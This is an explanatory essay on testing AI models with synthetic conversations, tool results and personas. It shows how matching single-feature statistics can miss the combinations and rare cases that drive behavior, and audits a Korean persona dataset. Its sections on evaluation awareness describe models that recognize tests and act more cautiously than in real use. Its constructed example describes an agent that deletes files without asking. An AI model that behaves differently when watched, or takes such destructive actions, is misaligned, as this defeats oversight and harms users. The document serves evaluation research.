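# Why matching summary statistics can miss the variation that changes AI behavior

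## How synthetic conversations are built and checked against real use

Before releasing a large language model, a program that writes text in response to earlier text, developers test how it behaves. Some models only chat, while others work as agents, calling tools such as a web search or a code editor and using the results to continue a task. In either role, a model's behavior depends on what came before, so good behavior on the first message is weak evidence of good behavior on the two-hundredth, or after the model has stored three months of notes on its user. Testers therefore want to observe models late in long conversations and tasks, which they often build themselves and may then check against real use.

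A model's deployment distribution is the range of situations in which it is used and how often each occurs. A synthetic state is a conversation, task history or memory that testers built rather than took from real use. Developers study synthetic states to learn how a model will behave across its deployment distribution. How much they can learn depends on how well similarity between synthetic states and real situations predicts similar behavior.

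### Why testers build long histories

Long conversation histories are slow to collect. *REALTALK* (2025) paired up ten participants and required each of them to send a partner at least 50 messages a day for 21 days, which produced ten long chats between people. Companies with popular products hold far more conversations, but those conversations are private. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) published ten people's conversations with an AI companion, with their consent. The dataset contains 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days, and two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages.

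Work with coding agents builds up long histories too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered 57 sessions from 29 donors. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns (messages from the user), and in one of them the agent took 9,643 steps. It would be impractical for a programmer to repeat a session that long for each new model. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynAE* that businesses testing their own agents may have too few records of agents at work for thorough testing, especially before launch, and that these records may contain private emails or travel details.

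### How testers build them

The easiest way to build a synthetic conversation is to edit the transcript, which the software around a chat model usually sends to the model again at every turn. Text that a tester adds to the history as if the model had written it is called a prefill. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes three places to put one: in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, in the opening words of the answer, or in a whole earlier turn. Safety testers use prefills for misalignment-continuation tests, in which the history shows the model already partway through a seriously harmful course of action and the testers watch whether it continues.

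A prefilled history can come from a real conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes real conversations in which users of older Claude models talked about suicide or self-harm and has a newer model continue from the middle. The company compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. It also notes that the test measures whether the new model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how it would have handled the same user from the start.

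Agents with a memory store notes from one conversation and fetch the relevant ones in a later conversation, so testers also build synthetic memories. *LongMemEval* (2024), a test of chat assistants, assembles a user's past conversations from several sources. A quarter of the filler sessions come from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT, a quarter from UltraChat, a set of machine-written dialogues, and half from the test's own simulations. A program then mixes in the sessions that contain the answer to the test question and assigns a date to every session. By contrast, Spencer's *Ground Truth First* (2026) starts with a script that generates facts about a fictional user, each with the period during which it is true. A language model then writes chats and emails that mention those facts.

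Researchers often build such a memory to see what changes as it grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 4,000 interactions for the office assistant of a medical practice, with 13 overlapping patient storylines. They replayed the first few hundred to fill the agent's memory, then put 40 requests to a read-only copy of it, and repeated this with the same requests every 200 interactions, so that a change in the answers would reflect the memory. They used generated interactions for control, and also ran the procedure on real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, for realism.

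Behnam and colleagues argue that people who generate conversation histories write them around the facts they intend to test, so nearly every message depends on earlier ones. In a random sample of messages from the study's ten real users, only 3.4% depended on earlier messages. A generated persona also tends to state its traits at the start, and nothing it says in month nine changes what it established in month four. Someone reading such a history one message at a time could find nothing odd.

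Prefills and synthetic memories give the model a history written in advance, while a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, responds to what the model has just written. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes using such simulators in tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where testers look for problems that emerge only over a long exchange. In an automated audit, one model, the auditor, creates the whole scenario for the model under test, the target. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the auditor starts from a short instruction about what to probe, plays the user, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls.

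Testers also simulate tool results by having another language model write what the tool would have returned. An agent needs a result for each command it runs, and a long task may involve hundreds of commands. Live websites and files change from day to day, so the original results are no longer available, and an untested agent with access to live systems can do damage.

Replaying real conversations stays closest to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes a recent conversation, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. Everything before that reply comes from the real conversation, though it took place with a different model. Ding and colleagues do something similar with their coding sessions. They copy a session at a chosen point, ask the copy a question and then discard the copy, so the question cannot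 affect later measurements.

### Marginals, joint distributions and tails

To check a synthetic state against real use, a tester has to decide what to compare. A feature is any measurable property of a conversation or task, such as its length, its topic or the number of typing errors. Customer-service chats make a convenient example. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, worked with real technical-support chats from a telecommunications company, which ran from 3 to 49 turns and averaged 20. Suppose that someone sorts 1,000 such chats by length and by the customer's mood, with these (invented) counts:

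| | Angry customer | Calm customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 turns | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 30 turns or fewer | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The marginal of a feature is its distribution taken alone, named for the totals in the margins of a table like this one. The marginal for length is 20% long and 80% short, and for mood it is 10% angry and 90% calm. The joint distribution is how often each combination occurs, given by the four numbers inside the table. Most of the angry customers here are in long chats, but you can't tell that from the totals, because the upper left cell could hold any number from 0 to 100 and the other three could be adjusted to keep every total the same. As features are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of marginals. Eight yes-or-no features have eight marginals and 256 combinations.

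The tail consists of the rare cases at the edge of a distribution. In the support chats, it might be the handful that run to 49 turns, or the one customer whose dead phone line also carries a medical alarm. Such cases barely change an average. If five of the 1,000 chats ran to 49 turns and a tester's synthetic set had none of them, the average length would drop from 20 turns to 19.9. Behnam and colleagues report a real example, in which a companion that looks only at the latest messages has the earlier message it needs 95.9% of the time overall, but only 2.2% of the time when that message lies far back.

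### Three kinds of realism check

A realism check tests whether synthetic states resemble real ones. The simplest kind compares feature distributions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated and real dialogues on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, linguistics, identity, knowledge and error. To keep the comparison fair, its procedure extracts the user's task from each real dialogue and has the simulator pursue the same task.

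In the SynAE framework, Wang and colleagues measure how much synthetic conversations differ from real ones. For categories such as topic, they use the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If real chats are 50% connection faults, 30% billing and 20% house moves, and synthetic ones are 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is half of 10 + 0 + 10, or 10 percentage points. This means 10% of the synthetic chats would need a new topic to match the real shares. For quantities such as length, they use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set must shift to match those in the other.

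These comparisons take one feature at a time, so they check only marginals. SynAE goes somewhat further with a measure that compares which tool an agent calls next, given the tools it has just called, which captures some of the combinations. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. They also report that typical test pipelines don't systematically check synthetic data against real data, so a developer who compares even the marginals is doing more than many others.

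Testers don't have to choose features in advance if they use a discriminator, a person or model that tries to tell synthetic examples from real ones. Veyret and colleagues train a classifier on an equal mix of real and synthetic chats, then measure its accuracy on chats it has not seen. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, while 100% means the classifier labels every chat correctly. Another version shows a judge one test transcript and one real transcript. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one, and at 50% the judge picks both kinds equally often. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use another copy of the target as the judge because they are worried about the target's ability to notice a test.

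Parity holds only relative to the discriminator, because a stronger one might find a difference that a weaker one missed. Veyret and colleagues also observe that synthetic chats can each look plausible to a human reader but fail, as a collection, to represent the real ones. For example, a judge who compares two transcripts at a time cannot tell that the test set contains too few angry customers.

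The remaining check looks for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), many capable models recognize tests and adjust their behavior, so a model may act more cautiously in tests than in real use, and the results may overstate its safety. Testers can search the target's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks staged. OpenAI also counts any reasoning about oversight, and separately asks the model to classify a transcript as real use or evaluation. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. A model's accuracy when asked to tell tests from real use is probably closer to an upper bound, because a model that can tell them apart when asked may never consider the difference otherwise.

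Some test scenarios deliberately include suspicious elements, such as unusual authority for the target or contradictory goals, because they may be needed to bring out the behavior under study. Anthropic's engineers leave these cues in place and try to remove avoidable ones, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool results. They added a classifier to Petri that checks what the auditor is about to send and requests a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. They also revised the scenarios by hand, using the target's remarks about being in a test to identify what needed fixing.

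### The inference from a match to behavior

This work supports the inference that if synthetic states match real use on the checked features, the behavior testers measure on them will hold in deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues state this assumption openly for automated audits, whose validity depends on the target behaving in the simulation as it would in real use. The inference would hold, apart from sampling error, if synthetic states reproduced the deployment distribution in every respect. No check covers every respect, so the inference depends on whether the model responds to the remaining differences.

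Six documented cases, from a synthetic population of South Korea to the conversations that OpenAI replays before a release, test three objections to matching summary statistics. First, matching each feature separately leaves combinations of features and rare cases unchecked, and the behavior that matters may occur there. Second, nobody knows which features a model responds to, so testers may have matched the wrong ones. Third, developers who tune a generator until it passes a check may end up with one that passes without being representative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target.

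## A constructed example in which every feature matches and behavior differs

Synthetic tasks can match real use exactly on every recorded feature and still fail to predict an agent's behavior, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a developer tests an agent on synthetic tasks and records three yes-or-no features of each task: whether the history is long, whether the user is impatient, and whether a tool has failed. Of the eight possible combinations, four occur in real use, equally often, and the other four make up the synthetic set, also in equal shares.

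| Long history | Impatient user | Tool failure | Share of real use | Share of synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 25% | 0% |
| no | yes | no | 25% | 0% |
| no | no | yes | 25% | 0% |
| yes | yes | yes | 25% | 0% |
| no | no | no | 0% | 25% |
| yes | yes | no | 0% | 25% |
| yes | no | yes | 0% | 25% |
| no | yes | yes | 0% | 25% |

Every real task has an odd number of yeses, and every synthetic task has an even number. The history is long in two of the four rows in each set, so its share is 50% in both, and the same is true of the other two features. Any two answers determine the third under the odd-or-even rule, so each combination of two answers appears in exactly one row of each set. For example, a long history with an impatient user makes up 25% of each set, as does every other combination of two features.

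Now suppose that the agent deletes files without asking when all three features are present, and never otherwise. It does this in 25% of real tasks and in 0% of synthetic ones. Testing on more synthetic tasks generated the same way would not reveal the problem, because none of them would have all three features. Rare failures are different, because they eventually show up in a large enough test. If the real and synthetic tasks were swapped, the developer would measure a 25% failure rate that never occurred in use.

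Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test to deployment. The failures could all occur in situations that the test almost never produces.

A developer who also compared correlations would still miss the difference, because every correlation between two of the features is zero in both sets. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, recommends comparing covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, because two data sets can have identical marginals and opposite correlations. When Riasat compared two image generators, the one with the better realism score (72 against 192) was much worse at preserving covariance (0.64 against 0.03, with lower being better on both measures). The three-feature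 example would pass the covariance check too, and Riasat notes that the measure does not capture dependence among three or more quantities. Counting the yeses in each task would reveal the difference, but the developer would have to think of doing so.

### The total variation bound

For each situation x, let p(x) be its share of real use, q(x) its share of the synthetic set, and b(x) the probability that the model misbehaves in it. The misbehavior rate in real use is the sum of p(x)b(x) over all situations, and the rate in testing is the sum of q(x)b(x). The gap between the two rates is therefore the sum of (p(x) − q(x))b(x).

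This difference is largest for a model that always misbehaves in situations more common in real use than in the synthetic set and never misbehaves elsewhere. It then equals the real share of those situations minus their synthetic share. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the real shares fall short by the same amount in the other situations, and the difference is half the sum of the absolute differences across all situations. This is the total variation distance, which SynAE applies to one category, such as topic, but which here applies to whole situations. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The rates of any behavior in the two sets differ by at most this distance.

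In the three-feature example, the distance is 1, so the bound allows a gap of up to 100 percentage points. The actual gap is 25 points because the agent misbehaves in only one of the four real combinations.

The example is extreme because the two sets share no combinations, but a milder version has the same flaw. In the milder version, each odd combination makes up 15% of real use and each even one 10%, and the synthetic set reverses these shares. All single features and pairs still match exactly. The distance falls to 0.2, and the agent now deletes files in 15% of real tasks and 10% of synthetic ones. The developer would discover the problem but underestimate its frequency by a third.

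The bound is too loose to be of much use for rare misbehavior. In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) consider three groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the test population and 40%, 20% and 40% of the deployment population, with the same performance within each group in both. The total variation distance is 0.3, so if a model failed in 1% of such tests, the bound would allow a failure rate of up to 31% in deployment. Kulynych and Asoodeh derive a sharper limit that also uses the ratios between the shares. No group is more than four times as common in deployment as in testing, so by their formula the failure rate could rise to 4% at most. This limit is much more useful, but it requires every group to appear in the tests. In the three-feature example, the dangerous combination has a synthetic share of zero, so the sharper limit doesn't apply.

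Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate the distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. Two long conversations almost never agree word for word, so counting exact matches would put even two batches of real conversations at a distance of 1. Testers can instead sort tasks into a fixed list of categories and compare the share in each, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) does for evaluation and deployment tasks. This method misses differences within a category.

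### What a discriminator's accuracy implies

Training a discriminator is one way to run a two-sample test, a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Suppose the discriminator classifies tasks from an equal mix of real and synthetic ones. If it labels every task "real", it is right half the time. Switching the label to "synthetic" wherever synthetic tasks are more common raises its accuracy by half the synthetic surplus there, and these surpluses add up to the total variation distance. The best possible discriminator is therefore right with probability 1/2 plus half the total variation distance, an identity that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists as folklore. The best possible accuracy is 60% at a distance of 0.2 and 100% at a distance of 1.

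An actual discriminator may do worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy sets only a minimum for the distance. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that the distance is at least twice the accuracy minus 1. At 80% accuracy the distance is therefore at least 0.6, but at 50% it is only known to be at least 0, which is true of any two distributions. To limit the gap in behavior, a developer needs a maximum for the distance, and a discriminator that fails to tell the distributions apart provides one only if it is close to the best possible.

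A discriminator that can use only two features of each task cannot beat 50% accuracy, even if it picks the second feature after seeing the first, because every pair of answers is equally common in both sets. Yet the true distance between the sets is 1, and a discriminator that counted the yeses would label every task correctly. Logistic regression, a standard method that scores examples by a weighted sum, would not separate the sets even with all three features. It would give every feature and every pair a weight of zero, because none of them is more common in one set than in the other.

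The opposite mistake is to assume that any difference a discriminator detects must affect behavior. If synthetic tasks had timestamps in an unusual format, a discriminator could tell the two sets apart with 100% accuracy even if the agent ignored timestamps and behaved identically in both.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trains until a discriminator can no longer tell its output from real data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the generator can reach this point while its output remains arbitrarily far from the real distribution by standard measures. For instance, it could memorize a long list of training examples and repeat them.

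*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the best discriminator of a given type can do little better than guess, no other discriminator of that type can do better. This still rules out large differences in any behavior simple enough for such a discriminator to compute. It also gives Ahlqvist and colleagues some support for using a copy of the target as the judge, though a model asked to compare transcripts may not use every difference that would affect its own behavior.

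### Counterexamples from domain adaptation

Features can also match while behavior differs in domain adaptation. This field studies classifiers that learn from labeled data in one setting, the source, and must then work in another, the target, where labels are missing. For a developer, the source corresponds to the synthetic tests, the target to deployment, and a classifier's errors to a model's misbehavior.

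Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, built an example that also relies on odd and even numbers. Its points are evenly spaced along a line. The odd-numbered points are the source and all have the label 0, while the even-numbered points are the target and all have the label 1. Any interval on the line contains nearly equal shares of the two sets, so a discriminator that can only test whether a point lies in some interval finds almost no difference between them, and the difference shrinks as the points get closer together. Yet the classifier that best fits the source using a single cutoff gets nearly every target point wrong. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no learning method can guarantee success from this kind of match alone, even if the same labeling rule applies to the source and the target.

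*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match perfectly. The source data are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the upper half labeled 1. The target data are numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the lower half labeled 1. A simple rule that assigns 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies both without error.

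Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number aligns the two sets. Both then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator could tell them apart. But the upper half has the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any answer a classifier gives for a number is therefore right in one set and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. A classifier with a perfect score on the source would get the entire target wrong. The alignment removed the information about which side of zero a number came from, which the classifier needed to label both sets correctly.

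Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognize handwritten and photographed digits while aligning the features of two data sets. Accuracy on the new data set rose for fewer than ten rounds of training, then slowly declined while accuracy on the original kept improving. They attribute the decline to the data sets having different proportions of each digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes another case where matching the features produced a classifier worse than random guessing, although training on the source data without matching would have worked.

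Matching can still be useful despite these results. Zhao and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two input distributions, plus a term for how much the correct labels for the same input differ between source and target. If the same input always has the same correct label, the last term is zero, and matching the full inputs is enough.

A model under test meets this condition for complete inputs because, with the same settings and tools, it is equally likely to misbehave on a given text whether a user or a tester wrote it. The condition can fail for summaries of the text, much as it was no longer possible to tell which set the aligned numbers came from.

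### When a match does guarantee equal behavior

A feature match does guarantee equal behavior when the behavior depends on the checked features in a simple enough way, such as when the probability of misbehavior is a weighted sum of the checked statistics. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so if the averages agree in real use and in testing, the misbehavior rates agree too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use this fact in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* to work out which differences a given set of discriminators can detect.

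If the trigger in the example were instead "long history and impatient user", whether or not a tool has failed, the agent would misbehave in 25% of both real and synthetic tasks. The developer has already checked that this pair makes up 25% of each set.

A less abrupt pattern also works. Suppose the agent's base rate of misbehavior is 2%, and that a long history adds 3 percentage points and an impatient user combined with a tool failure adds 5. In each set, half the tasks have a long history and a quarter have both an impatient user and a tool failure, so the overall rate is 2 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 4.75% in both, even though the sets have no task type in common.

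The guarantee also extends to imperfect matches. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap in behavior is at most the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by the largest mismatch in any checked statistic. If the shares in the last example were off by up to 4 percentage points, the misbehavior rate would be off by at most 8% of that, or 0.32 percentage points. When the behavior is only approximately a weighted sum, the limit grows by twice the approximation's largest error.

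The closest weighted sum of single features and pairs is off from the all-three trigger by one eighth in each of the eight combinations. So if all pairs match between two sets, the rate of a trigger that needs three features at once can differ by at most twice that, or 25 points. The original example has exactly this gap, so it is the worst case.

Developers don't know how a model's behavior depends on the features. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about domain adaptation, whose success often depends entirely on suitable assumptions about things nobody can observe.

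Such assumptions can turn out to be reasonable. *A theory of learning from different domains* includes an experiment in which classifiers learned to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books or kitchenware, and were then tested on reviews of clothing. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the product types apart and used it to measure the distance between them. This distance correlated well with the classifiers' errors on clothing, which made it useful for ranking the product types to train on, but it was far too large to serve as a numerical limit on the error.

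Two things made matching more likely to work here. The discriminator and the review classifier both computed weighted sums of the same word and phrase counts, so the discriminator could detect any difference that could mislead the classifier. Words of praise and complaint also mean much the same for a book as for a coat, so one rule could work well for all the products. A developer who compares conversations by length and topic has no comparable reason to think the model's behavior depends on those features in a simple way.

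### Why testers can't check every combination

Comparing the share of every combination would fix this, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Three features have eight combinations, while 20 features have 1,048,576, along with 20 marginals and 190 pairs. A sample of 10,000 real conversations would leave more than 99% of those combinations empty, and the developer could not tell which empty ones never occur and which are just uncommon. Features with more than two values, such as length or topic, increase the number further.

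Checking every group of three features is more practical, since 20 features form 1,140 such groups, and it would expose the flaw in the example. But the same example can be built with four features, where real tasks again have an odd number of yeses and synthetic tasks an even number. Every group of three features would then match, and the check would miss the difference.

The possible difference in behavior shrinks as larger groups of features are matched. If all groups of three match, the rate of a trigger that needs four features at once can differ by at most 12.5 points. If all groups of nine match, the rate of a trigger that needs ten can differ by at most one task in 512. (A model that misbehaved whenever an odd number of features was present could still differ by 100 points, but it is hard to see why a model would do that.) Whether one in 512 is tolerable depends on the behavior. It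 probably is for a clumsy tone, but an agent that handled a million tasks a day could delete files without asking almost 2,000 times daily, and its developer might never have seen it happen in a test.

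## A million synthetic Koreans with correct totals and wrong combinations

Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset NVIDIA released in April 2026, has a simpler version of this problem. Several of its single features agree closely with official statistics, but some pairs of features do not. The dataset contains one million personas of fictitious South Korean adults. Each persona is a profile that a language model uses to play a user or answer a survey. If a developer draws simulated users from the dataset, any wrong combinations carry over into the test conversations.

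Researchers already use the personas in this way. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used an OpenAI model to answer questionnaire items as 1,300 of the personas, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses them as citizens in simulated policy debates.

### How NVIDIA generated the personas

NVIDIA built the dataset with two models, according to Hugging Face's tutorial *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026). A probabilistic graphical model, which encodes how some characteristics depend on others, provides the statistical basis for fields such as sex, age, region, education and occupation. Google's language model Gemma-4-31B then writes descriptions of each person in Korean. The population figures come from the national statistics service, KOSIS, and the names from the Supreme Court of Korea. The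 tutorial describes every persona as "demographically accurate" and suggests loading one into an agent's instructions to give it a Korean identity.

A graphical model can only reproduce the dependences that its builders put in. NVIDIA states on the dataset's card, the page that documents it, that a person's sex, income, education and field of study "influence occupation assignment independently", without interactions between them. Taken literally, this means that the effect of a person's sex on their occupation can't vary with what they studied, though women can still be rarer among machine operators than among clerks. The audit described below found a larger problem in the links between occupation and single characteristics, which were too weak.

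### Where the personas match official statistics

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compares the personas with public Korean statistics. For sex, the total variation distance is 0.0006, so the share of women is off by 0.06 percentage points. Provincial shares are off by the same amount on average, and the age distribution is also very close. Education matches less closely, and the share of personas with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 percentage points too high.

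Some combinations of features also match the real population. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) examined the 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. NVIDIA's documentation does not say that it treated these three features as independent. The personas' distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.0056, about what chance alone would produce in a million random draws. Their distance from the April 2026 population register was 0.0181. It would have been 0.0520 if NVIDIA had matched the three marginals perfectly but drawn each feature independently.

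Much of the difference between 0.0056 and 0.0181 comes from the choice of official statistics. The registered population changed by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, partly because the share of people aged 70 and over grew. An unchanged set that matched at the start of 2025 would no longer match by April 2026. Splitting age into single years also revealed 25 combinations with no personas.

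### Cramér's V and the 0.7 threshold

To compare combinations, Bae uses Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For each cell of a table, one squares the difference between the actual share and the share expected if the features were unrelated, then divides by the expected share. One then adds up the results, divides the sum by one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and takes the square root.

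In the invented table of 1,000 support chats, 200 chats were long, 100 customers were angry, and 80 of the angry customers were in long chats. If mood and length were unrelated, we would expect only 20 angry customers in long chats, a difference of 60. The other three cells are also off by 60 chats each, and the sum is 0.25. With two rows and two columns, the divisor is 1, so V is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5.

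Bae computes V for the personas and for the official reference, corrects both for statistical bias, and divides the personas' value by the reference's. Bae flags the comparison if the ratio is below 0.7.

Bae acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic. It is not a significance test and is not calibrated to any level of harm. A synthetic set of support chats with the right totals would pass even if it had 62 angry customers in long chats instead of 80. Whether the missing 18 matter depends on how the model treats such customers, which V does not measure.

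| Features compared | V in personas | V in reference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 | Flagged |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 | Fails |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 | Flagged, but depends on job coding |
| Sex, age and labor-force participation | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 | Passes |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 | Passes (control) |
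| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 | Passes (control) |

A comparison can also pass with large errors, because V measures the strength of an association and not its pattern. Labor-force participation passes, yet the rate for men aged 19 to 29 is 61% among the personas and 45% in the official figures. (Part of this gap may come from how the two sources define participation.)

### The combinations that fail

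Among the personas, the link between field of study and occupation has nearly disappeared. In a survey of Korean university graduates, 18.1% of those who studied engineering, manufacturing or construction worked as plant or machine operators, compared with 3.3% of arts and humanities graduates. The figures for the personas are 3.8% and 2.8%, a gap of one point instead of almost 15. In the survey, 83% of education graduates had professional jobs, compared with 40% of personas with education degrees.

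The survey covers recent graduates, while the personas are up to 99 years old, so Bae repeated the comparison using only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees. The shortfall of machine operators among engineering graduates hardly changed, going from 14.3 to 14.5 points. The survey is also several years older than the dataset, but Bae argues that the differences in graduates' ages and survey date explain only the smaller gaps.

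The personas include too many women in male-dominated occupations. Women make up 39.5% of managers among the personas but 18.8% in official employment figures. For plant and machine operators, the shares are 29.3% and 9.7%. In clerical work, where most workers are women, their share among the personas is 12 percentage points too low. These errors partly cancel, and the overall share of women stays correct.

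The largest discrepancy is in military service, which is compulsory for South Korean men. Bae estimates from conscription and population figures that 26 to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are in service at any time; the higher figure includes those doing social service. Among male personas, the share on active duty stays between about 1.1 and 1.7% from age 19 to 50, and is higher at 31 to 35 than at 19 to 25, the reverse of the real pattern.

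The age bands don't match exactly, because the personas' youngest band runs to 25. But even if nobody aged 23 to 25 served, the real share across that band would be roughly 15%, more than ten times the 1.13% among the personas. Bae had no official table of service by age and built the reference from the conscription rules, so the V of 0.224 is approximate.

Bae could not determine what caused these failures. NVIDIA may have deliberately chosen a flatter distribution, the language model may have pulled jobs toward an even mix, or the sampling software's default settings may have caused them. Complete independence between sex and occupation can't be the explanation, because women's share still ranges from 25% in craft work to 59% in service jobs.

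### How far the verdicts hold up

Whether the personas pass the sex-by-occupation test depends on how one sorts their jobs into classes. The personas have 2,120 different job titles, while official statistics use nine major classes. An automatic rule that matched words in the titles gave the ratio of 0.578. Bae then reviewed 757 titles by hand and, for example, moved building guards (28,754 records) from service work to elementary occupations. The ratio rose to 0.725 for the reviewed titles alone and to 0.713 when the rule classified the rest. Both of these ratios pass.

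Bae also reassigned up to 20% of the job codes at random, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 in all 100 runs. This is weak support for the flag, because random errors tend to weaken an association and lower the ratio. The women's shares are better evidence, because even with the hand-reviewed codes, women make up 38.5% of managers and 29.2% of machine operators, about two and three times the official figures, respectively. The flattening appears under either coding, but the pass or fail result depends on which side of an arbitrary cutoff the ratio falls.

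The two controls test whether the audit would fail every dataset. First names vary with birth year as expected, with old-fashioned names such as Sunja belonging to 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. Marital status by sex is off by at most 2.9 points. Bae warns that NVIDIA may have sampled directly from the statistics used in these comparisons, so they are better evidence that the audit can recognize a match than that the personas are sound in general. A separate comparison in the audit also weakens the marital control, because the personas' unmarried share there is 9.3 points too low.

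Results for NVIDIA's persona sets for other countries are mixed. Bae counted the occupational groups in which the personas' share of women was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the official share. The count was four of nine groups in Korea, five of ten in the United States, four of eight in India, four of seven in Singapore, one of six in Brazil and none of six in France. The Japanese personas are labeled by industry instead of occupation, and two of seven industries fell outside the range. Among American construction laborers, the share of women was 46.5 percentage points too high.

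These counts are not a ranking of quality, partly because broad groups hide errors. When Bae merged the Korean occupations into six groups, the count fell from four of nine to two of six. The counts also depend on the reference data. India's count rose from four to seven when Bae used the 2011 census instead of a recent labor survey.

### From wrong personas to wrong test results

Bae's audit measured the data, not the behavior of any model tested with it, but it did include a simple statistical classifier that learned to predict a persona's occupation from sex, age and education. On personas it had not seen, its predicted mix of occupations was almost exactly right, at a distance of 0.001 from the actual mix. On 816 real workers from a national survey, the distance was 0.159 and its accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower.

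Correct demographics would not guarantee correct behavior either. Song and Hong point out that accurate demographics limit the error in a simulated survey only if synthetic people in each group answer as real ones do. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had two models each answer questions about media use as roughly 8,000 of the personas, then weighted the answers to match the real mix of sex and age. The estimated usage rates were still off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. One of the models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, underestimated video streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points. The weighting rules out a wrong mix of sexes and ages as the cause, though other wrong combinations may have contributed.

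The missing conscripts could distort a test of an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant's users are South Korean men aged 19 to 22, of whom 27% are serving, and it errs in 10% of conversations with serving conscripts and in no others. Its real error rate is 2.7%. If a developer tests it on simulated users from the persona set, of whom 1.13% are serving (the share in the youngest age band), the measured error rate is 0.11%, about 24 times too low. In 1,000 test conversations, the developer would expect about one error instead of 27, and would see none about a third of the time.

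If the assistant also erred in 1% of its other conversations, the real error rate would be 3.4% and the measured rate would be 1.1%. The developer would find some errors and might have no reason to suspect that a group was missing.

A developer who knew the true share could count each conversation with a conscript about 24 times. That would make the average right, but with only 11 such conversations in the test, one more or one fewer error would shift the estimate by 2.4 points. Generating several hundred extra conversations with conscripts and giving each one less weight would work much better.

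The damage depends on who uses the assistant. If all South Korean adults used it equally, conscripts would be about 0.6% of users, and their errors would add 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate. The problem would be hard to see even in a perfectly representative test unless the developer looked at conscripts separately.

### What a covariance check would catch

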